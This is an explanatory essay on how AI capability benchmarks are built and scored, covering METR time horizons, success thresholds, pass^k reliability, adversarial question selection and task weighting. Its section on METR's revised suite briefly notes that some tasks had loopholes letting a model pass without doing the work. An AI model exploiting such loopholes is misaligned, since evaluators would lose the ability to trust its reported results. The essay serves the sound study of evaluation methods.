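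Computer-use tasks give a more mixed result. *OSWORLD 2.0*, which XLANG Lab published in June 2026, has 108 tasks, such as filing an expense claim with evidence from emails and bank records. The tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. *OSWORLD 2.0* classes a task as easy for people if it should take them less than 30 minutes, and hard if it should take more than two hours. It classes a task as easy for AI if the average partial score of five models was above 0.7, and hard if the average was below 0.3.

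| Difficulty for people | Share of tasks that were hard for AI |
|---|---|
| Easy (under 30 min) | 44.4% |
| Medium (30 min to 2 h) | 57.4% |
| Hard (over 2 h) | 76.3% |

Longer tasks were therefore generally harder for AI, but only 11.1% of the tasks that were easy for people were also easy for AI. One task involves closing a pop-up window that moves around the screen. The models work from occasional screenshots, and by the time they click, the window has moved. Human completion time alone would not reveal this problem, because a person closes the window without thinking and in almost no time.

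The 11.1% is weaker evidence than it looks, because it may represent only one task out of nine. Of the human-easy tasks, 11.1% were easy for AI, 44.4% were medium and 44.4% were hard, which matches a split of one, four and four. In that case, the figure would have doubled if one more of the nine had been easy for AI. Full completion rates suggest the same pattern less precisely. The best models completed 20 to 24% of tasks shorter than 45 minutes, and none of those longer than 163 minutes. Length made success less likely, but the models also failed to complete most short tasks.

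The link between human completion time and model success can also weaken as models improve. METR found that on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best models did not do much worse on questions that take people longer. A benchmark may stop being useful for estimating time horizons as scores approach the maximum.

### Why equal multiples of time are not equal steps

Even if longer tasks are always harder, each doubling of human time need not add the same amount of difficulty, as METR's formula assumes. In their reanalysis of October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian replaced log2 t with a flexible function f, which can rise quickly in some places and slowly in others but never falls:

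ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log2 t)

All the AI systems share the same f and β, and each has its own α, which measures its ability. A fuller version of the model also gives each task its own difficulty, which can be higher or lower than its human time suggests. To compare the flexible version with the straight line, Nguyen and Fithian set aside a fifth of the task families at a time, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the results they had set aside. The flexible version did better on all 12 measures of accuracy, although for most individual systems the improvement was too small to be certain.

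The fitted function is close to a straight line except for the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where horizons are very sensitive to small changes in ability. If difficulty rose only a quarter as fast there as elsewhere, an improvement that would normally double a model's horizon would multiply it by 16, from two minutes to 32. This would look like four doublings on METR's chart, and a reader would think the model had improved four times as much as one whose horizon went from one hour to two.

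Nguyen and Fithian distinguish two properties that such a scale needs. Predictiveness is how well human time predicts AI success, and comparability is whether the same multiple of human time means the same change in difficulty everywhere. METR's suite has good predictiveness overall but lacks comparability because of the flat stretch. Other researchers had already tested predictiveness in several domains, but none seem to have examined comparability.

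The correction mainly changes the estimates for older models. It makes the most difference for six systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their new estimates are outside METR's original confidence intervals. For the strongest systems, the straight and flexible versions give nearly the same curve. GPT-4's four-minute horizon is in the affected range, so the chart is least reliable for the progress made by models of its generation.

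METR's chart may still be a good record of ability on this set of tasks, even where its minutes and hours are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled each system's ability, α, and plotted it on the same axis as METR's horizons. The two sets of points were almost identical, and METR's horizons were closer to these abilities than to the corrected horizons. A system's α depends on its results on every task, so a flat stretch in one part of the range has little effect on it.

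Equal distances on the chart need not be equally important gains. A rise of one unit in log-odds takes a model's success rate from 50% to 73% on one task and from 88% to 95% on another. The first gain adds more successes, but the second removes more than half of the failures and may be worth more to someone who needs reliable work. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has the equal units that make temperature scales useful, where one more degree is always the same amount hotter. If that is right, time horizons can show which of two models is better and how much longer its tasks are, but not that it is twice as capable.

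Nguyen and Fithian add that the function could become flat or steep again beyond about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in METR's suite. A flat stretch would make horizons rise sharply after a modest improvement in models, and a steep one would slow their growth even if models kept improving at the same rate. Forecasts about month-long projects assume neither happens.

### Recording more than one kind of difficulty

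Human completion time leaves out some of what makes a task hard for AI. Kwa and colleagues found that models succeeded less often on messier tasks, such as those where the situation changes while the model is working, even among tasks of similar length. A test made mostly of tidy tasks would therefore give longer horizons than real work would, even if every human time were correct.

Sometimes no single ranking of tasks by difficulty is right for every model, because the kind of task that is easier for one is harder for another. *OSWORLD 2.0* labels each task with the challenges it contains, from a list of ten. GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 51.2 on tasks that need visual precision and 43.1 on tasks where the model should stop and ask the user a question. Claude Opus 4.7 showed the opposite pattern, with 43.9 on the visual tasks and 52.0 on the tasks that call for a question.

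One proposal is to record several properties of each task, such as how long it takes a person, the calendar time a similar project takes, its price, and how much help a person had to give the AI. Researchers could then check which properties predict failure and look for patterns in the failures that no property predicts. Another proposal is to measure a task by the total cost of the human and AI labour it requires. If an engineer worked for four hours at $100 an hour and used $30 of AI, the task would cost $430. Test-takers could then use AI as they normally do, which matters now that few programmers want to spend days on a task without it. But AI keeps getting cheaper and better, so researchers would need to measure the cost of a task again every few months.

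Human completion time has faults, but researchers can measure it before any model has attempted the task. Difficulty scores like those of Liu and colleagues are calculated from AI models' results, so they are only available afterwards. When task length doesn't predict models' success, METR recommends reporting a plain percentage score instead of a time horizon.

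## Choosing how often the AI must succeed

A success threshold is the success rate a model must reach to count as able to do a task. METR's best-known time horizons use a threshold of 50%, but a company that wanted a model to handle its invoices would want a much higher one. Raising the threshold shortens every model's horizon and can change which of two models has the longer one.

### Reading other thresholds from the same curve

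Because log-odds fall by β with each doubling of human time on METR's curve, the horizon at any threshold p follows from the 50% horizon:

h_p = h_50 / 2^(L/β), where L = ln(p / (1 − p))

At an 80% success rate, L is 1.39. If β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings below the 50% horizon, so a 50% horizon of 60 minutes means an 80% horizon of 12 minutes. At 99%, L is 4.6 and the horizon is 7.7 doublings below the 50% horizon, or 18 seconds.

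The ranking can change because β differs between models. In the table, two invented models have 50% horizons of 60 and 40 minutes, but model B has a β of 1, so its success rate falls more steeply as tasks get longer.

| Success threshold | Model A (β = 0.6) | Model B (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 min | 40 min |
| 80% | 12 min | 15 min |
| 95% | 2 min | 5 min |
| 99% | 18 s | 1 min 39 s |

Model A leads at success thresholds up to about 71%, and model B leads above that. Both rankings are correct because A is more likely to succeed on tasks longer than about 22 minutes, and B on shorter ones.

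For real models, Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The two grew at almost the same pace, doubling every 204 and 207 days. The choice of threshold therefore greatly affects estimates of what a model can do today, but apparently has much less effect on estimates of how fast models are improving.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. One of the study's main authors, writing for METR, calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought/robustness check". If a model starts solving long tasks it used to fail, its fitted curve can flatten and cross 80% at a shorter task length, even though the model got no worse at any task. The author recommends a more flexible curve to anyone with enough tasks to fit one.

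### Why METR does not publish 99% horizons

Soon after METR's study, the research group Epoch AI asked why so little work had been automated if AI could do hour-long tasks. Most emails take less than an hour to write, and people still write them. Part of Epoch's answer was that real tasks often require success rates of 95% or more. Epoch extended METR's curve and estimated that a one-hour horizon would shrink to less than a minute at 99%. It assumed that raising the odds of success by any factor shortens the horizon by the same factor, so going from even odds to 99 to 1 turns an hour into about 36 seconds. The table gives half that, 18 seconds, only because it uses a slope of 0.6 instead of Epoch's 0.69.

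Epoch itself calls this a naive extrapolation, and METR does not think anyone can estimate 99% horizons from current test suites. METR estimates that this would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths. A simple calculation gives a similar number. A model with a true success rate of exactly 99% has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tasks in a row, so a perfect record on 300 tasks is good evidence of a rate above 99%. With only 30 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 95% would have a 21% chance of a perfect record.

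Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed data on 228 tasks, ranging in length from seconds to 30 hours. Running each task more times would not make up for having too few tasks, because attempts at the same task tend to have the same result, as they did for GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon. The tasks must also be varied enough to include the kind that a model would fail in actual use.

Faulty tasks also make a 99% horizon hard to measure. If 2% of tasks have a wrong answer key or are impossible to complete, a perfect model scores 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero. The share of faulty tasks would have to be far below 1%. METR adds that the tasks would need to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to time people on them reliably.

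METR still expects horizons at higher thresholds to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% trends are so alike. That may well be right, but the 80% horizon is not a sensitive check. If β rose from 0.6 to 0.8 and the 50% horizon stayed the same, the 80% horizon would grow by half, but the 99% horizon would almost quadruple. Models could be getting more dependable on short tasks considerably faster or slower than METR's chart suggests.

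### People also fail more often on longer tasks

High thresholds may be unfair to models, because people fail too. In the study by Kwa and colleagues, people succeeded in 95% of attempts at the shortest tasks (236 of 249) but only 51% of attempts at the longer ones (286 of 558). Epoch puts human success at nearly 100% on four-second tasks and about 50% on one-hour tasks. If skilled professionals complete only half of hour-long tasks, a model that must complete 80% of them to get credit is held to a higher standard than they are. A fixed threshold would then understate how close models are to people, especially on long tasks.

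Epoch AI takes this seriously but replies that many of the human failures had causes that don't apply to AI, such as missing expertise, boredom or interruptions. The pay also encouraged people to guess quickly, or to drop a task for one they expected to pay more.

The points about boredom and pay are convincing, but the point about expertise is less so, because a model isn't excused when it fails for lack of knowledge. Kwa and colleagues also didn't excuse o1 for abandoning tasks early, its most common way of failing.

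An alternative is to drop the fixed threshold and find the longest tasks on which a model succeeds at least as often as people. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and a β of 0.6, while people have a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.4. Both succeed 77% of the time on 15-minute tasks, and the model does better on anything shorter, so its horizon relative to people is 15 minutes. But if better pay raised people's 50% horizon from two hours to four, the model's relative horizon would fall to less than four minutes. METR collected its human data mainly to measure completion times, and people's failure rates in that data probably depend too much on pay to support such a sensitive calculation.

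A timed test also understates how reliable people are in a normal job, where they can ask a colleague or take another day. The human success rates are a good reason not to treat an 80% or 99% horizon as a measure of how far models are from human level, but they don't show that models are already as dependable as employees.

### All-or-nothing scoring and the floor effect

A threshold can also apply within a single task. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a model gets credit only if every part of its work is right. In the earlier example of a ten-step puzzle, a rise from 50% to 70% accuracy per step raises the score only from 0.1% to 2.8%, and a score of 60% requires 95% accuracy per step.

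On a test with 120 such puzzles, the rise in accuracy per step from 50% to 70% would probably increase the number solved from zero to about three. Because of this floor effect, a score of zero would be consistent with any accuracy per step up to about 69%.

A 2023 dispute over "emergent" abilities was largely about this calculation. Researchers had reported that some abilities, such as multi-digit arithmetic, appeared suddenly once language models reached a certain size. Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford replied that many of the jumps came from the scoring. When they measured how far an answer was from the correct one, instead of marking it right or wrong, the same models' performance improved smoothly with size.

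Partial credit isn't always better, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, describe a benchmark of 507 office tasks where all-or-nothing scoring makes sense. A model talks to a simulated customer or employee and uses business software to process a refund, change a booking or update an insurance claim. A program then runs several checks, each scored 0 or 1, and multiplies the results, so one failed check fails the task. If a model looks up the right policy and calculates the right refund but pays it to the wrong customer, partial credit would make the attempt look nearly successful.

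All-or-nothing scores show how useful a model is now, while scores for individual steps show improvement earlier. A benchmark can report both if it records each check separately.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Benchmark makers can apply the same strictness to repeated attempts. Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k counts it only if all k succeed. With a single attempt the two are identical. With more attempts, they can separate models that look equally good on one try, as two invented models show:

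| Model | One attempt | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 80% of tasks | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Solves every task 80% of the time | 80% | over 99.9% | 33% |

Real models are somewhere between these two. On the office tasks, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and completed 47.5% of tasks in all 20 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 66.5% chance of success, it would have completed only about 0.03% of tasks every time, so its failures were mostly concentrated in particular tasks.

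Other benchmarks show the same clustering. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of how well models operate particle physics software, ran ten models five times each on 28 tasks. All five runs had the same outcome in 82.5% of the 280 combinations of model and task. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), agents passed 19.3% of single runs and passed all five runs in 13.8% of five-run sequences. If the runs had been independent, the second figure would also have been almost zero.

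Clustering makes models more predictable than their single-attempt scores suggest, but it doesn't make them reliable. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, agents passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time. A single run cannot distinguish these 12 from the other 12.

Differences between models can also grow when they must succeed every time. On the office tasks, Kimi-K3 scored 57.4% on single attempts, nine percentage points behind Claude Opus 5, but 17.6% when it had to succeed in all 20 attempts (pass^20), 30 points behind. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts but only 10.9% every time, so someone who saw only the first figure would badly overestimate its reliability.

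The harness affects reliability too. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) compared models that wrote engineering simulation code in a single pass with the same models working in harnesses. Most of the gains came from models more often solving tasks they had already solved at least once. The best combination, Claude Opus 5 in the OpenHands harness, reached only 78.8% on pass^3.

### Humanity's First Exam

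Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) in November 2026 to apply this kind of strictness to tasks that are easy for people. The exam is meant to measure the "reliability floor", or how consistently a model gets elementary questions right. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

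Kelly and colleagues began with social media posts about elementary mistakes by new models. They expanded these into a trial set of 500 prompts, from which they identified 23 narrow abilities, such as counting objects or following a formatting rule. They then wrote new "seed" prompts. Each had to test one ability, be easy to explain, need no expertise, and make a leading model's failure look absurd. At least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also had to fail it at least once in four attempts.

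This produced 321 seeds. The final exam has 136 families covering 20 abilities. Each family has a seed and three variants, for a total of 544 prompts. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. At least three of four human raters had answered each seed correctly. Google DeepMind keeps 432 of the prompts private so that developers cannot train on them.

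The 18 models had no web search or code to help them, and each answered every prompt six times. The main scores are:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| pass@1 | The share of prompts a model answers correctly on a single attempt |
| family pass@4 | The share of families a model can solve at least once |
| family pass^4 | The share of families where all 16 answers are right (four attempts at each of four prompts) |
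| Family Reliability Gap | family pass@4 minus family pass^4 |

The top five models scored 96 to 98% on single attempts and 100% on family pass@4, but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4, which requires all 16 answers to be right. GPT-6.2 Astra was the best, with 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on family pass^4. On the same measure, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. The weakest model scored 18.6%, although it solved at least 98.5% of families at least once. The gap between the two family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

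Getting 16 answers right in a row is hard even for an accurate model. If errors were independent, a model with 96% accuracy would get all 16 right in 52% of families, and a model with 98% accuracy would do so in 72%. The top five did considerably better than that, so their errors were clustered. GPT-6.2 Astra got 2.2% of answers wrong, and those errors fell in about ten families, where it must have been wrong more than a quarter of the time. It was close to perfect on the other 126. Errors confined to a few families are easier to deal with than errors that could turn up anywhere, provided users know which families those are.

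Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 316 of the exam's 544 prompts include an image. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). Extra reasoning time helped much less with images than with text.

The 85.8% does not show how models compare with people. Faisal reports that the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is lower than the top five models' single-attempt scores. If errors were independent, a person that accurate would get all 16 answers right only 21% of the time. A person's errors would surely cluster too, and someone who saw the same question four times would remember their first answer, so there is no obvious human equivalent of family pass^4. The exam shows that the best models are inconsistent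 on some very easy questions, but not that they are less accurate than people on such questions overall. It also doesn't show how often models fail on everyday questions, since every seed had already caused at least one model to fail.

The family score also combines two kinds of consistency, which *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) calls sampling stability and perturbation stability. Sampling stability is how similar a model's responses are when it gets the same prompt again, and perturbation stability is how similar they are when irrelevant details change. A model that always fails one variant and a model that makes one random slip in 16 answers both fail the whole family. Taking the most common of several answers would correct most random slips, but it would not help with a variant that the model always gets wrong.

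### Matching the threshold to the use

A 50% threshold is sensible for tracking progress over time. Tasks that a model almost always passes or almost always fails reveal little about small changes in its ability, so the most informative tasks are those it passes about half the time. Estimating the 50% horizon takes fewer tasks than estimating any other, and the result is less sensitive to faulty tasks.

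Someone deciding whether to delegate a task to an AI needs to know the consequences of a failure. Suppose the task takes a person T hours, checking the AI's work takes c hours, and the person redoes the task whenever the AI has failed. With a success rate of p, delegation takes c + (1 − p)T hours of human time on average, so it saves time if p is greater than c/T. For an hour-long task, the success rate must be above 10% if checking takes six minutes, and above 80% if checking takes 48 minutes.

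When nobody checks the AI's work, the success rate it needs depends on how much damage an unnoticed failure does. If such a failure takes 50 hours to fix and delegating the task saves one hour, the AI must succeed more than 98% of the time to be worth using. METR's author also gives a figure of 98% or more for some tasks where reliability is critical and the results are hard to verify. Failures can be hard to spot even in routine work. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts ended normally after the model had made valid changes to the records, so nothing would have alerted a supervisor.

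Long automated workflows also need high reliability, because errors accumulate. Rojas notes that a model with 96 to 98% accuracy can still fail most multi-step tasks. At 97% per step, a workflow of 23 or more steps fails more than half the time, if errors are independent and nothing catches them. For these workflows, pass^k on the actual steps is more informative than any time horizon.

A much lower threshold is enough when a computer can easily check the result, as it can with a formal proof or a program that comes with good tests. If a model succeeds on 10% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20. The real chance is usually lower because failures on the same task tend to occur together, so evaluators should measure pass@k (the chance of at least one success in k attempts) by running repeated attempts, not calculate it by assuming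 independence.

Tests of dangerous abilities also need a low threshold. Someone using a model to break into a computer system can often try again after a failure and may need to succeed only once. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts could already be dangerous, even though it would fail at a 50% threshold.

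## Choosing which tasks go in and how much each counts

Suppose that a newer model scores 12% on a human-easy task family where an older one scored 10%, and 80% on a human-hard family where the older one scored 40%. A test maker who wants to report a single score must decide how much each family counts. The figures are invented, but the choice makes this much difference to the total:

| Weights (easy/hard) | Older model | Newer model | Gain in points |
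|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 13.0 | 18.8 | 5.8 |
| 50/50 | 25.0 | 46.0 | 21.0 |
| 10/90 | 37.0 | 73.2 | 36.2 |

Which gain is right depends on what the total is meant to represent. The last row is relevant to a firm that spends nine-tenths of its hours on the hard kind of work, and the first row to someone who mostly wants help with the easy kind.

Weights can also reverse a ranking. A third model that scored 60% on the easy family and 50% on the hard one would beat the newer model by 40 points under the first set of weights and lose to it by 22 points under the last.

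Test makers often set weights without meaning to. If a benchmark reports the share of tasks solved, and 90 of its 100 tasks are easy puzzles, then the puzzles have a weight of 90%.

### Choosing tasks because models fail them

Adversarial selection means choosing test items because current models fail them. This makes a model's starting score low regardless of its general ability.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known set of tasks that are hard for people, 2,500 academic questions written by nearly 1,000 experts. One is about how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Contributors first had to try each question on several leading models. The organizers rejected questions the models answered correctly, and let a multiple-choice question go forward only if the models did worse on average than random guessing. More than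 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed, and human reviewers then chose from those.

The first published scores on Humanity's Last Exam ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini. Phan and colleagues say these low scores are "partially by design", because the organizers had thrown out questions that models answered correctly. GPT-4o's 2.7% is therefore not an estimate of the share of expert-level questions it could answer.

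Adversarial selection can distort comparisons with people even more. Suppose a model and a person each correctly answer 80% of a large pool of questions, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a test maker keeps only the questions the model missed, the model scores zero and the person still scores about 80%. Keeping only the questions the person missed would reverse the result. Human-easy tests often require both that people succeed and that models struggle. ARC's puzzles are one example, and Humanity's First Exam, by Kelly and colleagues, is another.

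Scores on these tests may then rise very fast. Suppose there are 100 tasks in order of difficulty, and the best model can do the first 50. A test maker picks tasks 51 to 70. When a new model can do the first 60, the top score rises from 50% to 60% on the full set, but from zero to 50% on the selected test. The selection therefore exaggerates both the first model's weakness and the progress since. A model that can do the first 70 scores 100% on the selected test, even though it still can't do the 30 hardest tasks.

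Luck also raises scores after selection, because a model that failed a question by chance may pass it the next time without having improved. Phan and colleagues explain the models' non-zero scores this way, and warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. They also thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, because scores on earlier benchmarks had quickly gone from near zero to near perfect. In October 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Because the questions changed, this score is not strictly comparable with the first ones.

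Keeping only the questions that models fail also tends to keep faulty questions. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question passes the filter. Suppose three in every 100 submitted questions have a wrong answer key, and the filter removes 80% of the sound questions but none of the faulty ones. About 19 sound questions and three faulty ones remain, so the faulty share rises from 3% to 13%. Expert review should catch some of these, but *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. A model that always gave the right answer would score about 84% on those 99.

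### Why test makers still look for failures

A test must leave models room to improve. When Phan and colleagues built their exam, leading models already scored over 90% on MMLU, a popular test of academic knowledge, so MMLU could show little further progress.

A more recent example is CritPt v2, a set of 70 research-level physics questions from which Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both models can also solve the 30 easier questions, their scores on the full set would be about 84% and 78%. In that case, dropping those questions lowered GPT-6 Astra's score by 12 points without any change in the model. It also widened the gap between the two models from six points to 11, which makes them easier to tell apart, and left their order unchanged.

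A well-chosen task that models fail can help explain their problems in practical work. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that benchmarks must keep finding places where models struggle, because tests on whole real-world jobs don't show why a model failed. Epoch's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the instruction manual, and asked which step each part first appears in. The best models got about 40% right on a task that people seem to finish in well under half an hour. Epoch AI is less interested in trick questions, because it finds failures on them increasingly hard to find and suspects that a model would usually catch such a mistake during a larger task.

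Some tasks that models fail are not worth including in a benchmark. A model may fail because it put a dollar sign in a field that should contain a plain number. Bercovich (2026) calls this clerical difficulty in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, which draws on experience reviewing tasks for Terminal Bench, a test of programming and system administration. Bercovich recommends reading the records of failed runs to see whether a task was hard or merely unfair.

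The standard for a hard task also rises as models improve. Terminal Bench's third edition excludes any task an average undergraduate could solve in under a few days, and Bercovich says that many tasks that seemed reasonable for the second edition would now be too easy. If a 2025 model scored 50% on one edition and a 2026 model scored 50% on the next, the newer model would seem no better. Running both models on the same edition avoids this problem, but the developer may have already withdrawn the older model.

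Adversarial selection does little harm to comparisons between today's models, provided the test maker didn't select against one of them in particular. It does much more harm to claims about how far models are behind people, or how fast they are catching up.

### How the mix of tasks affected METR's trend

METR's results also depend on its mix of tasks, even though it did not choose them because models failed them. The leading models' horizons in 2025 were mostly between one and four hours, but only 14 of the 170 tasks in METR's first suite were in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, but its horizon was just under an hour because it failed all six tasks of two to four hours, most of which were security puzzles. Completing one or two of those six would have lengthened its horizon noticeably.

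A horizon that depends on so few tasks is also easy to influence. METR's researchers had published short descriptions of the tasks, and most of the tasks in this range involved security or machine learning. A developer could have trained a model on similar problems, even without METR's chart in mind, because customers pay for those same skills. The resulting horizon would be accurate for METR's tasks but would overstate the model's ability at other software work. This is a strong reason not to draw conclusions from one model's position on the chart. It matters less for the trend since 2019, which is based on many more models and on tasks of every length.

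METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its horizons. In March 2026 it recalculated them without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Most models' horizons changed by no more than 10%, but that of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to seven hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from removing five RE-Bench tasks from the suite of 228. Opus 4.6 nearly always succeeded on four of them that Opus 4.5 had often failed. Anthropic said that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorized them. Opus 4.6 seems to be particularly good at this kind of work, so its horizon depends on how much of it the suite contains.

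METR weights tasks so that large families of similar tasks don't dominate. Each task in a family of n has a weight of 1/√n, so the family's total weight is √n. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a family of one, instead of 16 times. Removing these weights changes the horizons by less than 10%, far less than Opus 4.6's horizon changed when RE-Bench was removed.

The release of Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026 shows what a revised suite can do to the trend. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. The ones it removed or changed generally had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring, or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work. The new suite had more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or longer, which made the estimates for strong models less uncertain. The upper limit of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 times its estimated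 horizon to 2.3 times. METR also re-estimated the horizons of older models:

| Model | First suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

The horizon grew 16-fold (four doublings) from this version of GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the first suite, and 59-fold (almost six doublings) on the second. METR also switched to different testing software, but says this accounts for a relatively small share of the changes. GPT-4's horizon was especially likely to change because it was only a few minutes long, a range where small differences in results have large effects.

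The trend became steeper because the horizons for older models fell and those for newer models rose. The doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for selecting them. Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time stayed at about 196 days, but this is a limited check because METR reused its old estimates for pre-2023 models.

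Some readers took the revision as news about AI progress. *METR Time Horizons* calls the faster estimates of progress the most relevant part of the update, and says that horizons are now growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. But METR's first suite had already given a doubling time of 109 days for models released since 2024, which is about tenfold growth a year. The contrast between threefold and tenfold therefore comes mainly from looking at a later period. The new tasks raised the estimate for that period from tenfold to about 17-fold.

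The mix of tasks may even partly explain the speed-up around 2024. Lewis points out that progress on METR's suite accelerated at about the time models had mastered the single-step tasks and moved on to the longer ones. If the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, steady improvement would look slow at first and faster once models reached those tasks. Later tests made up of long tasks would also show the faster rate, so they could not rule this out. It would be more informative to retest models from before and after 2024 on tasks that separate models equally well at every length.

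### How a few points become a doubling

The scale used to report a test's results can influence apparent progress as much as the mix of tasks does. Overall, o3 completed 66% of METR's tasks, GPT-5 completed 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 75%. On the first suite, their time horizons were 94, 138 and 289 minutes. From o3 to Opus 4.5, the completion rate rose by nine percentage points, while the time horizon roughly tripled.

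How much a higher score raises a model's horizon depends on how the tasks are spread across lengths. METR's tasks range from one second to 30 hours, or almost 17 doublings. If every doubling contained the same number of tasks, each would hold about 6% of them. A model that doubled its horizon would then complete about six percentage points more of the suite. A gain of nine points would mean one and a half doublings, or nearly a threefold increase in horizon, which is close to what METR measured.

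A chart of percentages would therefore show slow, steady progress in 2025, while a chart of horizons would show ability rising rapidly, even though both would be based on much the same results. People could choose the chart that suited what they already believed, whether they thought AI was stalling or expected rapid automation.

Lewis, who doubts that any measure of AI has equal units, considers what would follow if capability were proportional to the horizon. The horizon rose from about five hours for Opus 4.5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6. This one update would then be a larger advance than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone would accept. A longer horizon may still be a reasonable guide to economic value, since employers pay for labour by the hour, though a model with twice the horizon doesn't necessarily save its user twice as much time, especially if its longer work takes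 longer to check and correct.

The same gain in a percentage score can represent different amounts of progress. Suppose a mathematics test has 300 problems, and 60 of them depend on the same technique. A model that learns this technique gains 20 percentage points. Another model might gain 20 points by getting better at every kind of problem, and its improvement is much more likely to carry over to other mathematics. Evaluators have to look at which problems each model solved to tell the two kinds of improvement apart.

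### Ways of setting the weights

Giving every family the same weight is simple and makes it harder for a test maker to favour a particular model. But the result depends on how the test maker divides the tasks into families. Splitting "coding" into web development, databases and debugging makes it count three times as much as each other family. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis gives 25% each to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Within these categories the weights are unequal, and no category is reserved for tasks that are easy for people. Equal weights are most useful when there is a separate reason for the categories, as when they represent four departments that matter equally to a company.

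The same index shows how much changing the tests can change a comparison. In its previous version, the best open-weights model (one that anyone can download once its developer releases the weights) was three points behind the leader. In version 5, which Artificial Analysis released in October 2026, the best was Kimi K3.1 Pro, 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Kimi's developer had not yet released its weights, and the best models that people could already download were 26 points behind. Kimi had the highest score on one programming test but was far behind on HLE-Diamond and on a new test of scientific work. Those two tests make up a quarter of the index but account for about seven of the 12 points. Someone interested only in programming has little reason to care about that part of the gap.

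Spreading tasks across difficulty levels, as METR does, has a different advantage, which is that weak and strong models can take the same test, because each will pass some tasks only some of the time. This makes the test suitable for measuring progress over many years. But a one-minute step and a day-long project can affect the score about equally, although their value to an employer is very different. The suite also still needs new, harder tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original horizons took human contractors eight hours or less, which is short for models that can do a day's work. A spread that is even for people, such as the same number of tasks for every doubling of human time, may not be even for AI.

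Weighting tasks by how much people use AI for them comes closest to measuring what people get from AI. The economist Tyler Cowen proposes this in Marginal Revolution's *A consumption basket approach to measuring AI progress*, modeled on the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure the cost of living. For AI in 2025, the basket would include homework help, travel plans, recipes and standard legal advice. The simplest weight for each use is the time people spend on it, but Cowen prefers the amount they would be willing to pay for it. He expects such an index to show enormous progress since late 2022 but much slower progress from now on, because many everyday answers are already so good that they can hardly improve.

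The basket is biased in the opposite direction from adversarial selection. People tend to use AI for things it already does well, so tasks it can't do get little or no weight. Scores start high and soon level off, even if models are rapidly learning to do work that nobody yet gives them. A nearly perfect average can also hide important gains in reliability. If the share of correct legal answers rises from 98% to 99%, the index barely moves, but the number of people who get wrong advice falls by half.

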